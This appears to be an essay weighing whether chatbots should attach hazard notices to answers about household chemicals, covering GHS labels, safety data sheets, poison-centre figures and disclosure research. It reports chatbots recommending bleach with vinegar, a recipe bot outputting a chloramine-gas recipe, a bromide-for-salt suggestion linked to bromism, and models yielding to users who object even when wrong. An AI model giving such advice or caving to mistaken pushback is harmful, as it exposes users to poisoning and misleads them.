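# Should language models attach hazard information when discussing everyday chemicals?

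## What chemical labels and safety data sheets say, and what a chatbot version would look like

Chemical hazard communication means telling people who handle a chemical what harm it can do and how to avoid it. Most of this information is on the container's label and in the safety data sheet (SDS), a longer technical document in which the supplier describes the chemical's hazards and safe handling. Many countries base their labels on the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations scheme.

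Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give advice about the same products. People ask them how to descale a kettle with vinegar, how long drain cleaner can sit in a sink, or whether acetone will take glue off a table. Their answers could include hazard information laid out like a label. Deciding whether they should requires knowing something about what a label contains and where its wording comes from.

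### From test data to label

Before the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the same liquid could count as flammable in one country but not in another, according to the United Nations' 2017 text of the scheme. Suppliers needed several labels for one product, and users saw different warnings for the same contents. Governments called for a single system at the 1992 Earth Summit, and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed one in July 2003. The scheme is not binding by itself. *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, describes it as a set of building blocks from which each country picks the parts it wants and writes them into its own rules.

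The UN revises the Globally Harmonized System (GHS) every two years, so anyone who built its standard phrases into a chatbot would have to keep them up to date. The current edition is the eleventh revision, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe posted on its website on 12 September 2025, according to *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*, a notice from the chemical-compliance consultancy CIRS. The changes described in the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) include criteria for substances that contribute to global warming and further edits to make the safety advice on labels easier to understand. CIRS reported that a twelfth revision was still in draft in July 2026.

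The hazard information on a label follows from classification. The supplier gathers and reviews the existing data on a substance and compares them with published criteria. The GHS requires no new tests. The substance is then placed in one or more hazard classes, each naming a kind of harm, such as "flammable liquid" or "eye irritation". UNITAR lists 17 kinds of physical hazard, and the 2017 UN text has ten chapters on health hazards and two on environmental ones. Most classes are divided into numbered categories of severity, with Category 1 the most severe.

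The next step is mechanical. For poisoning by mouth, for example, the criterion is the acute toxicity estimate, which is roughly the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of a group of test animals.

| Category | Estimate (mg/kg) | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | up to 5 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
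| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

The band an estimate falls in determines the symbol and words the supplier must use. Countries have some choice about how far down the scale to require warnings. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) stops at Category 4 in its workplace rules, *Appendix C to §1910.1200*. A substance with an estimate of 3,000 mg/kg therefore gets a swallowing warning under the full scheme but not under the American rules.

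### The parts of a label

The GHS standardizes three label elements exactly. The pictogram is one of nine black symbols, each in a red-framed diamond. Its meaning may not be obvious, so UNITAR's leaflet *Hazard Communication and the Globally Harmonized System* advises treating it as a signal to read the rest of the label. The signal word is "Danger" for more severe hazards and "Warning" for less severe ones; some of the mildest categories have none. The hazard statement is a standard phrase that describes the harm, like those in the last column above.

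Each hazard statement also has a code, such as H225 for "Highly flammable liquid and vapour". The codes are for reference only and should not replace the phrase, according to the United Nations' *Classification and Labelling Summary Tables* (2017). A chatbot that printed "H225, H319" would be giving the user codes meant for specialists.

Precautionary statements tell the reader how to prevent harm, respond to a spill or exposure, and store and dispose of the chemical. The GHS treats their wording as guidance, although some national authorities have made particular statements mandatory. A chemical with several hazards can have a long list of these statements, which suppliers shorten. *Telling others about the classification*, from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, puts the usual maximum at six. OSHA also lets suppliers combine statements to save space and omit any that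 they can show are inappropriate for the product.

The remaining elements are the product identifier, which must match the name on the SDS, and the supplier's name, address and telephone number. Suppliers may add information that does not contradict the standard elements or cast doubt on them.

When a chemical has more than one hazard, the supplier prints every hazard statement but only the more severe signal word. Some pictograms also replace others. For instance, a label with a skull and crossbones omits the exclamation mark that would otherwise indicate a milder poisoning hazard.

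### The safety data sheet

A safety data sheet (SDS) has 16 sections in a fixed order. Older American documents use the name Material Safety Data Sheet. The new name and the uniform American format came with a 2012 revision of OSHA's rules, according to the agency's brief for workers, *Hazard Communication Standard*.

| Purpose | Sections |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying the product and its hazards | 1 Identification of product and supplier; 2 Hazards identification, including the label elements; 3 Composition and ingredients |
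| Dealing with an emergency | 4 First aid; 5 Firefighting; 6 Accidental release |
| Working with it day to day | 7 Handling and storage; 8 Exposure controls and personal protection |
| Technical data | 9 Physical and chemical properties; 10 Stability and reactivity; 11 Toxicology |
| Environment, waste, transport and law | 12 Ecology; 13 Disposal; 14 Transport; 15 Regulation |
| Record-keeping | 16 Other information, including revision dates |

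Suppliers write these sheets for workplaces, not for consumers. Employers use them to plan training and protective measures, and must keep them accessible to employees, as OSHA's *Hazard Communication Safety Data Sheets* states. UNITAR lists consumers as possible readers, after transport workers, emergency responders and poison centres, but expects labels to be the main tool for consumers. Much of the content would be hard to use at home. Section 8, for example, gives occupational exposure limits, which are of little use to someone who cannot measure the vapour in a bathroom.

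If the preparer of a safety data sheet finds no relevant information for a required element, the sheet has to say so, according to Florida Tech's *Safety Data Sheet Information*, a university guidance page. This prevents readers from mistaking missing information for evidence that there is no hazard. A chatbot notice modelled on these sheets would need a similar rule.

### Acetone, worked through

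Acetone is a solvent that shops sell as nail polish remover and as a paint and glue remover. Rathburn's *Safety Data Sheet Acetone* (2024), from a chemical supplier, puts it in three hazard classes under European rules. The European Commission's *Acetone Data collection sheet* gives the same two health classifications. Each class brings its own label elements:

| Classification | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
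| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flammable liquid, Category 2 | Flame | Danger | Highly flammable liquid and vapour |
| Eye irritation, Category 2 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Causes serious eye irritation |
| Specific target organ toxicity (single exposure), Category 3 | Exclamation mark | Warning | May cause drowsiness or dizziness |

On the label, the two exclamation marks become one and "Danger" replaces "Warning". Rathburn also prints a statement about dry skin, which is a European addition to the GHS. The precautions on ignition and eye rinsing below follow Sigma-Aldrich's *Acetone* (2023), another supplier's sheet, in slightly condensed form, and the others adapt standard GHS phrases. Put together in roughly the order of a sample label that the United Nations (2017) gives for a liquid in the same flammability category, the hazard notice might look like this:

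A label-style warning for acetone would show the flame and exclamation mark pictograms and the signal word "Danger". It would state that the liquid and vapour are highly flammable, that acetone causes serious eye irritation and may cause drowsiness or dizziness, and that repeated exposure may cause skin dryness or cracking. The precautions would be not to smoke, to keep acetone away from heat, hot surfaces, sparks, open flames and other ignition sources, to use it only outdoors or in a well-ventilated area, and to wear eye protection. For eye contact, the instructions would be to rinse cautiously with water for several minutes, remove contact lenses if that is easy to do, and continue rinsing. The warning would also cover storage in a cool, well-ventilated place and disposal of the contents and container under local rules, and it would refer readers to the container for the supplier.

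That notice is just under a hundred words long and lists six precautions, so it could be longer than the answer above it if the question were "does acetone remove superglue?"

The last line of the notice raises a problem, because a label covers one product from one supplier, while a chatbot usually has only the name the user typed. The notice above describes pure acetone, but a bottle of remover may be a mixture whose concentration gives it a different classification. Labels also differ by country, so a chatbot with users in many countries would have to decide whose version to follow, including whether to keep the sentence about dry skin.

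Nail polish remover has a further oddity. The GHS does not cover cosmetics at the point of consumption, as UNITAR notes, so a small bottle from the cosmetics aisle may have no GHS label at all, while a tin of acetone from a hardware shop has the full set of elements. The same notice would repeat the label for one buyer and give the other something that was never on the bottle. (Both products come under the GHS in workplaces where staff may be exposed to them.)

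### Hazard and risk

A hazard is the harm a substance can do, and risk is how likely and how severe that harm is at the actual concentration and use. The 2017 UN text gives the formula hazard × exposure = risk, so reducing either factor reduces the risk. Acetone is equally flammable, and carries the same hazard statement, in a closed bottle and in an open tray beside a lit stove, but only the tray is likely to start a fire. Health effects also depend on exposure. An assessment quoted in the European Commission's sheet reports marked irritation at 1,000 millilitres of acetone vapour per cubic metre of air, but only weak, reversible reactions in some people at 500.

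GHS classification is based only on hazard, but national authorities may also consider the likelihood of injury when they decide what a consumer product's label must include. Some systems leave long-term health effects off consumer labels on the grounds that exposure at home is short, but still list immediate and physical hazards. The United Nations cautions that this reasoning can fail when a construction worker regularly uses a consumer paint or adhesive.

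Suppliers print the same label for every buyer and cannot tell how any of them will use the product. People asking a chatbot often describe that use, including the amount, the room and the purpose, but they tend not to give the exact contents of the bottle, which the supplier knows.

### Four kinds of message

A model can do several things when a question involves a hazardous chemical, and people often fail to distinguish them. Suppose a user wants to strip old glue from a basement floor with a litre of acetone and mentions that the gas water heater is in the same room.

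A hazard notice is a fixed-format block of GHS-style information attached to the answer. Here it would be the acetone notice above, which would be the same if the user had asked about removing varnish from one fingernail. It covers ignition sources in general but does not mention the water heater.

A specific warning appears at the step it concerns and names the danger and what to do about it. Before telling the user to pour the acetone, the model might write that its vapour can spread along the floor to the heater's flame and ignite, so the user should turn the heater off and ventilate the room first. The warning doesn't mention contact lenses or dry skin. How good it is depends on whether the model picks the right danger.

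A disclaimer is a statement about the model's own limits, such as "I am an AI and not a safety professional". It may be true and even useful, but it gives the user no information about acetone.

A model that refuses doesn't explain how to strip the floor, though it may suggest hiring a contractor. The user still has the litre of acetone and the water heater, and unless the model gives a reason, the user learns nothing new about either.

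A cautious answer often combines several of these. They still need separate names, because evidence about one does not apply to the others. For example, users who skip disclaimers might still read a sentence about their own water heater.

### The question and the three positions

Should a language model include hazard information when it answers an everyday question about a chemical, and if so, in what form? The concern is accidental harm to ordinary users, not deliberate misuse. One position is that every such answer should carry a hazard notice. Another is that the model should give hazard information only if the user asks for it. A third is that the model should give a specific warning, but only where its answer could lead someone into danger.

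## The case for a hazard notice on every chemistry answer

People don't ask about a danger they have never heard of. If a chatbot gives hazard information only on request, most of it will go to users who already suspect a problem. The National Capital Poison Center, which advises the American public on poisonings, describes a 43-year-old woman who cleaned her toilet with a product containing hydrochloric acid, forgot to flush, and then used a second cleaner containing bleach. Her eyes watered, her nose and throat felt irritated, and she started coughing. She called a poison centre and learned from the specialist who answered that acid and bleach form chlorine gas.

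Her bottles presumably had labels, which did not help her. Supporters of a notice on every answer can reply that people who read labels do so when they buy or first open a product, whereas they see a chatbot's notice while deciding what to do. The answer may also reach someone who cannot see the label because the bottle is in another room or still in the shop.

A chatbot can also leave out precautions that its source includes. TechIssuesToday reported that a user asked Amazon's assistant Alexa how to get black mould off a washing machine. Alexa recommended "white vinegar, chlorine bleach, baking soda, and dish soap" in a single sentence. Vinegar is an acid, so mixing it with bleach can release chlorine. The web page that Alexa cited gave vinegar and bleach as separate methods, each with its own steps and precautions. If every answer naming bleach had to carry a bleach notice, the user would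 have seen at least some of those precautions.

A universal rule also requires very little judgment. A model that warns selectively has to identify dangerous questions, and it will sometimes get this wrong, especially when the user leaves out an important detail. Under a universal rule, a user who forgets to mention a gas heater still gets the same hazard information.

Many people now take advice from chatbots on matters that can hurt them. In a West Health-Gallup survey of about 5,600 American adults, one in four used chatbots for health information (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The survey didn't cover cleaning, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people a hazard notice might reach.

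### What people know about cleaning products

*Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reports a May 2020 survey of 502 American adults for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which posted the results that June. From a list of statements based on CDC advice, respondents picked the ones they had heard were true.

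| Advice | Share who had heard it |
| --- | --- |
| Keep cleaners and disinfectants out of children's reach | 79% |
| Ventilate the room | 73% |
| Wear gloves with some products | 71% |
| Wash hands afterwards | 68% |
| Wear eye protection with some products | 64% |
| Do not mix bleach with ammonia | 58% |
| Keep hand sanitizer out of children's reach | 54% |
| Do not mix bleach with vinegar | 35% |
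| Dilute bleach only with water at room temperature | 23% |

Only about a third picked the statement about vinegar, which is a food as well as a cleaner and does not look like it could help produce a poisonous gas. The other two-thirds did not necessarily think the mixture was safe, since some may have skimmed the list and others may never have considered the question.

The same survey found that 82% of respondents agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they knew how to clean and disinfect their homes safely. Only 35% picked the vinegar statement, so at least 47% of the sample agreed that they could clean safely but didn't pick it. This is the best support in the survey for the claim that people won't ask, because someone who feels competent has little reason to add "and is this safe?" to a question about cleaning a bin.

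The table gives less support for copying a label. The acetone notice in the previous section covered ventilation and eye protection. Much of a similar bleach notice would be advice that roughly two-thirds of these respondents had already heard. The big gaps in their knowledge are about what to mix and how to dilute, so a useful notice would have to cover those.

Gharpure and colleagues also found that 39% of respondents reported at least one high-risk practice in the previous month intended to prevent coronavirus infection. Nineteen percent reported putting bleach on food, 18% using household cleaners on their hands or skin, 10% misting the body with a cleaning or disinfectant spray, 6% inhaling vapours from cleaners, and 4% drinking or gargling diluted bleach. People who reported a risky practice were more likely than the others to report a health problem that they blamed on cleaning products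 (39% against 16%).

These figures come from the first months of a pandemic, when frightened people were trying things they might never have tried before, and the question also covered other members of the household. The respondents belonged to an opt-in internet panel. Gharpure and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population but warned that the panel might still not be representative. The survey doesn't measure how many Americans wash lettuce in bleach today, but it does show that many people will misuse a familiar product when they think they have a reason to.

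### How often people get hurt

US poison centres handled 2,092,689 human exposures in 2024, the latest year with published figures, according to their national association, America's Poison Centers (2026). Household cleaning products were among the substances most often involved. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* ranks them first among children aged five and under, with 87,031 cases (about 10% of the substances reported for that group), and fifth among adults, with 74,838 cases (about 6%).

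Most exposures cause little or no injury. Across all substances, 83% of the 2024 exposures were nontoxic or minimally toxic, or had at most a minor effect. Only 0.3% of the unintentional ones ended in a major effect or death.

Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds Household Cleaning Products Remain a Leading Source of Child Injury* (2026) estimates that injuries from these products sent children aged five and under to American emergency departments about 240,800 times between 2007 and 2022. The researchers called for better child-resistant packaging, especially for spray bottles. Children this young often can't read a hazard notice in a chatbot's answer. The notice could remind a parent to put the bottle away, but that was already the best-known advice in the CDC survey.

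Adults who mix cleaners are a better test of what a notice could do, because the person who gets hurt is often the one following the instructions. Bleach can give off chlorine when it meets an acid and chloramine when it meets ammonia. *Trends in chlorine and chloramine gas exposures* (2024) counted 85,104 exposures to these two gases in poison-centre records from 2015 to 2022. The yearly total rose 61%, from 8,385 to 13,503, with the biggest jump in 2020. About 85% of the exposures happened in the person's own home. Most were unintentional and mild, but hospitals admitted 1,649 people, 619 of them to critical care, and 26 people died. The study recommends more public education on using cleaning products safely, and a notice in a chatbot's answer would be one way to provide it.

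A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on severe cases. A hundred-word notice takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Suppose a mild exposure leads to four hours of coughing and worry. The notice then saves time overall if it prevents at least one such exposure per 580 or so readings. For an injury that requires three weeks in hospital, preventing one per 73,000 or so readings is enough. The calculation omits pain and lasting damage, and so understates the benefit of a notice. It also omits warning fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many that did not matter, which could make the true burden of a notice much greater than 25 seconds of reading.

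These counts show that the accidents are common enough to be worth preventing, but not how many people were following a chatbot's advice. Nearly all of the 2015–2022 gas exposures happened before ChatGPT existed. The only evidence that chatbots can contribute to such accidents comes from individual incidents.

### Three incidents

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched Savey Meal-bot, an AI tool that made recipes from leftovers. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, had seen its odder suggestions on social media and asked it for a meal using only water, bleach and ammonia, according to the NZ Herald. Newshub (2023) reported that the bot produced a recipe for chloramine gas, which it called an "aromatic water mix" and advised serving chilled.

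Hehir was testing the bot and was in no danger of drinking the result. He told Newshub he had expected "some sort of protection or warning", but said anyone who followed the recipe would have to be "a real idiot". Pak'nSave's parent company, Foodstuffs, said it had built in rules to keep out items that weren't ingredients. The bot mostly failed to recognize what Newshub's reporters entered, so the rules may have worked some of the time. According to the Daily Beast, the company complained that a "small minority" had used the tool inappropriately.

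The bot was not short of disclaimers. Its website already told users that nobody had reviewed the recipes and that they might not be suitable for consumption. After the incident, according to *AI Turns Deadly*, an article on the dangerous outputs of language models, the bot began adding a line telling users to rely on their own judgment. Neither text mentioned bleach, ammonia or gas. Someone who didn't know about chloramine would have read both and known no more about it than before, whereas even a crude hazard notice could have named it. (The better fix, of course, is for a recipe bot to reject bleach.)

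The second incident, from 2025, is closer to ordinary use. A Reddit user asked ChatGPT for tips on cleaning some bins. Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* reports that the chatbot suggested a solution of hot water, dish soap and half a cup of vinegar, with "a few glugs of bleach" as an optional extra. When the user pointed out the mistake, ChatGPT replied in capital letters that nobody should ever mix bleach and vinegar, and explained that they create chlorine gas.

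Supporters of a universal notice worry about this kind of accident, in which someone asks an innocent question about ordinary products and the dangerous step looks like a helpful extra. This user avoided harm because they already knew about the reaction. Nearly two-thirds of the CDC's respondents had not picked the statement that would have alerted them to it.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes the third incident. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of his admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, poisoning from too much bromide, which can cause psychosis. Doctors saw it often in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter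 medicines contained bromide.

A man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3). He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

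His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what ChatGPT had told him. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, though according to the case report this was probably for other purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with, its suggestions included bromide. The reply had a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. When Live Science sent questions for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the company pointed to its terms of use, under which users should not treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice.

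Of the three incidents, this one best supports putting a notice on every answer, not just those that seem risky. "What can chloride be replaced with?" could come from a student doing chemistry homework. A model might well find no sign of danger in the question, but if it attached a notice whenever it named a chemical, its answer would have included one for sodium bromide.

That notice would still have needed to warn about repeated exposure, because this man poisoned himself slowly, with every meal. GHS statements about swallowing cover a single dose, and damage from repeated exposure is a separate hazard class. If the notice had left that class out, he could have read it, concluded that a pinch was safe, and carried on.

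The case is also dated, since the doctors thought the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None of them made the bromide mistake. Illingworth concluded that the problem now was what the chatbots left out.

If that is right, there is still an argument for a notice, but a different one. A user may notice bad advice, as the Reddit user did, but nothing in the answer alerts them to a missing warning. Still, this was a small test of health questions, and it doesn't show how often current chatbots omit the hazards of a drain cleaner.

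### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

The evidence of omission is better in medicine, although it concerns disclaimers rather than hazard notices. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 in each of five areas. Each model answered every question three times. The study used automatic phrase matching and manual review to find disclaimers in the answers.

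| Models released in | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health, where they appeared 80.7% of the time. Its rate was 0.3% on medication safety and drug interactions, the area most like household chemicals. Across all models and years, the medication rate was 2.5%. Disclaimers were therefore rare from the start in answers about which substances are dangerous together, so they had little room to decline.

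Rates also differ widely between companies, which averages don't show. Of two models released in 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash put a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included none.

Sharma and colleagues called for disclaimers to be a "non-optional safety feature" of every medical answer. Their reasoning carries over fairly easily to hazard notices. Users may mistake a fluent answer for one that an expert has approved, and optional warnings may disappear without an announcement. The researchers could not tell which changes to the models caused the decline in disclaimers, so they can't say whether the companies intended it. In tests with medical images, the models that diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. This worried Sharma and colleagues because even an accurate model does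 not replace a doctor, though a developer might find the pattern reasonable.

The study counted only statements about the model, though, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor and warnings about the drug itself did not count. An answer that explained why two medicines were dangerous together, but didn't mention the model's limits, would have scored zero. The recipe bot's statement about its unreviewed recipes is much closer to what the study counted, and it contained nothing about the gas. The study therefore cannot show whether hazard information has become rarer.

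It also ends with models from early 2025, several generations behind those people use now. A later study of five chatbots gives some reason to think the confident tone persisted. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the chatbots answered 250 health questions with "few caveats or disclaimers" and refused only two. The questions covered areas such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition, so the study doesn't settle how the models handle bleach either.

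Sharma and colleagues called for compulsory disclaimers, but they wanted the text to adapt to the seriousness of the case and the kind of question, which a fixed notice cannot do.

### When the model that makes the mistake also writes the notice

An obvious objection is that the model that recommended bleach with vinegar in the bin-cleaning case would also have written the hazard notice. If it missed the danger of combining them when it wrote the recipe, there is little reason to expect that it would have noticed three lines later.

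One answer is to have a simple program, rather than the model, supply the notice. The program could scan the finished response for the names of chemicals, look each one up in a list that a chemist has checked, and print the stored text underneath. It would not have to understand the recipe, because the word "bleach" would be enough to bring up a line saying never to mix it with vinegar, other acids or ammonia. If the recipe called for bleach and vinegar, the notice below it would forbid the combination. Publishing that contradiction would embarrass the company, but a user who read to the end would probably stop and check.

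The stored text would need careful writing. GHS hazard statements describe a product on its own, so a notice built only from them could miss the danger in the bin, which came from a combination. A safety data sheet would cover that in section 10. The warning "keep away from acids" would also fail anyone who didn't think of vinegar as an acid. Even a checked list would still have to match the bottle the user owns.

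Even if the model writes the notice itself, it may still get the notice right after getting the recipe wrong. ChatGPT explained the chlorine reaction as soon as the user objected, so it could produce the right information, and a question about the hazards of bleach prompts for that information more directly than a question about dirty bins. Putting the notice before the recipe might also help, because a language model produces text a piece at a time and what it has already written influences what comes next. A warning about bleach could then influence which ingredients it chooses.

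This is plausible, but the incident is weak evidence for it. The user had already told ChatGPT it had made a mistake, which was a large hint, and language models often give way to users who object, even when those users are wrong. A fairer test would give models questions that have led to dangerous recipes before, require a notice each time, and count how often the notice names the danger.

A harder objection for supporters is that software able to recognize bleach and vinegar in the same recipe could send the recipe back for correction, which would protect the user better than printing a notice that contradicts it. The notice would then matter only when the recipe was safe. Suppose ChatGPT had recommended only hot water, dish soap and vinegar. The user scrubs the bin, finds that it still smells, and adds bleach. The answer contained no mistake to correct, and the user had no reason to ask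 another question. A notice about vinegar could have prevented the accident if it mentioned bleach.

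## The case for leaving warnings out unless the user asks

Some people think a chatbot should leave hazard information out unless the user asks for it. Their main reason is that people skip most of the standard warnings they come across, and a notice about vinegar helps only someone who reads it. They still expect the answer to be right, and would correct a dangerous recipe rather than put a warning under it.

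Supporters of this view can also argue that asking about hazards has become easy. Someone with a question about drain cleaner used to have to read the small print or call the manufacturer. A chatbot user can type "is this safe?" and get an answer about the sink they have just described.

### The failure of mandated disclosure

The most developed argument against standard warnings comes from the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* is about mandated disclosure, in which the law makes a business or professional give people information before a decision, as with mortgage terms, surgical consent forms and privacy policies. They suggest in the book's opening line, which Ben-Shahar (2014) quotes in a summary with the same title, that American law may use this technique more than any other and get the least from it.

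*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) collects evidence that people don't read, understand or use disclosures. The website PCpitstop put a $1,000 offer in a software licence, and nobody claimed it until four months and 3,000 downloads later. In one study, roughly one person in a thousand scrolled through the terms before accepting them online. Patients were often able to answer only a third to a half of simple questions about an explanation they had just received, even when it was far fuller than a doctor can normally give.

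*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) argues that shorter and clearer forms would not solve the problem. An American consumer agency designed a mortgage form that did well in experiments, but borrowers at a real closing receive at least 50 forms. The article compares people's attention to an overgrazed common, because each new disclosure uses up a little of it and no lawmaker is responsible for the total.

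Their critique is about laws, but it also applies to hazard notices that a chatbot developer might adopt voluntarily. They object to "pre-packaged" information that someone else has decided the reader needs, and a hazard notice fits that description.

### A bleach question, step by step

If a user asks how much bleach to add to a bucket of mop water, a warning can prevent an accident only if several people do their part.

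Whoever drafts the bleach notice has to decide what it includes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that lawmakers often act on "trouble stories", individual misfortunes that may not represent a widespread problem. The recipe bot, the dirty bins and the man with bromism are such stories. Each gives the drafter a reason to add a line, and few people campaign to remove one, so the notice tends to grow.

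A chatbot that attaches a hazard warning has to choose the right one without knowing how strong a user's bleach is or what else is in the bottle.

Next, the user has to read the warning, but they wanted a number and may start mopping as soon as they have it. If they do read on, they have to understand that "keep away from acids" applies to the toilet cleaner in the same cupboard. Finally, they have to remember this when they reach for that cleaner ten minutes later.

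The earlier estimate was that a notice saves time overall if it prevents one mild gas exposure per 580 or so readings. If only one reader in four understands the notice and acts on it, about one reader in 145 would have to be heading for an accident for the notice to save time. That seems far too many for a question about mopping. American poison centres recorded 13,503 chlorine and chloramine exposures in 2022. If 50 million households had used bleach once that year, that would be one exposure per 3,700 uses, and many households use it far more often. Poison centres don't hear about every case, but the gap between one in 145 and one in 3,700 is large.

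This is a good argument against adding a warning to the answer about mopping. It is much weaker when someone says they have just put descaler in the toilet and asks whether bleach would work better, because that person is far more likely to get hurt.

Supporters of leaving warnings out would add that a warning's drawbacks go beyond the time it takes to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that drug warnings contain so much information that they numb the people who use them, an effect they call "crying wolf". If the same thing happens with chatbots, a warning about mopping makes a later warning about descaler less effective. Experiments would be needed to find out how quickly people stop paying attention.

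### When disclosure works

In *TMI?*, a review of the book, New York University law professor Bubb (2015) accepts much of this critique but not its conclusion that the law should presume against disclosure. Bubb would test each disclosure requirement and keep the ones that work. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, and a well-known study found that food-borne illness fell by 20%. A study of similar schemes in San Diego and New York found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score in the next.

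Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information, such as a restaurant grade, can be useful. "Never mix bleach with vinegar" is almost as simple, and far simpler than a mortgage. This seems to me the weakest point in applying their argument to household chemicals, but it supports only a short warning. A hundred-word notice with six precautions is more like the forms they criticize. The New York grades also suggest that a simple message does little good if it is often wrong.

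Some disclosures may work without teaching anyone anything. Bubb cites a study in which posting calorie counts on Starbucks menus cut the calories in an average purchase by 6%. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choice. The numbers may have reminded them to consider these things. If hazard warnings work this way too, "open a window" could be worth including even for people who have already heard that advice.

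In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, raises another objection: the book mixes up information that governments require with the small print that companies write to protect themselves from lawsuits. Chatbot answers can contain both. "I am not a professional" is close to self-protective small print, while a line about chlorine gas is closer to a required label. Evidence that nobody reads software licences therefore counts more against disclaimers than against warnings.

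Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that people facing a hard choice usually want advice rather than data. A chatbot user has asked for advice, which is a reason not to attach a data sheet but a poor one for leaving out every warning, since a friend who knew some chemistry would probably mention the danger of bleach.

### Questions that involve no handling

Many people who ask about chemicals don't plan to handle any. A child may want to know why vinegar smells, or a cook may wonder what baking soda is made of. A notice about eye protection would help neither of them. Baking soda normally has no GHS hazard classification, so there would be no classified hazard to list.

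Even when the user plans to handle a chemical, a long notice is a burden, especially in speech, because a listener can't skim. The acetone notice would take about 40 seconds to read aloud, and someone who asked five questions while removing glue from a table would spend more than three minutes listening to it. A developer could limit the notice to once per conversation, but it would still delay the first answer.

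A question's wording doesn't always show whether the user is handling a chemical, which complicates the case for leaving warnings out. "Why does my bathroom smell like a swimming pool?" looks a lot like the question about vinegar, but the person asking may have just mixed two cleaners and be breathing the resulting gas. The question about replacing chloride also sounded like homework.

### The label on the bottle

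Supporters of omitting warnings by default can also argue that the user already has a better source of hazard information in the product's label, because the manufacturer knows what is in the bottle. A chatbot's warning would at best repeat the label and could contradict it.

Leaving warnings out works well for someone using one product from its original container. It fails when someone has poured cleaner into an old spray bottle, or when the label has worn off. A general notice might not help them much either, since a chatbot can't look up "the blue stuff under the sink". The most useful reply would tell the user not to mix or use a liquid they can't identify, but someone who assumes they know what it is won't ask.

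Combinations are a bigger problem, because the user has to connect the acid listed on one bottle with the bleach listed on the other. A chatbot with information about both products can make that connection for them.

Other people in the home may never see the bottle. A child may ask a voice assistant how to make a potion, or a parent may ask how to remove a stain and pass the answer on to a teenager. People with poor eyesight, or who don't read the language on the label, may depend on the chatbot even when holding the bottle. Requiring users to ask for hazard information is hardest on those who know least about what to ask. A fixed notice may not serve them well either, since Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure helps educated people most.

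### Treating adults as careless

An unrequested warning can imply that the user is ignorant or reckless. A professional cleaner who asks for a dilution ratio every morning doesn't need a daily reminder to wear gloves. On this view, adults are entitled to decide how much they want to know about the risks they take in their own homes, and repeated warnings they didn't ask for are disrespectful even when accurate.

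Choosing what to ignore is part of running one's own life. Defenders of disclosure also appeal to autonomy, arguing that people need information to make their own choices, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that reading every disclosure would make someone freer. They imagine a man called Chris Consumer who tries it. He starts with the warnings on his pills and his toaster, and doesn't turn on the evening's football game until the third quarter.

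I find this convincing for risks that people know about, such as acetone's flammability, because someone who knows the risk can choose not to be reminded of it. But someone who has never heard that mixing vinegar and bleach makes a poisonous gas hasn't chosen to accept that risk, and the CDC survey suggests that there are many such people. The gas may also reach a child or a flatmate who had no say.

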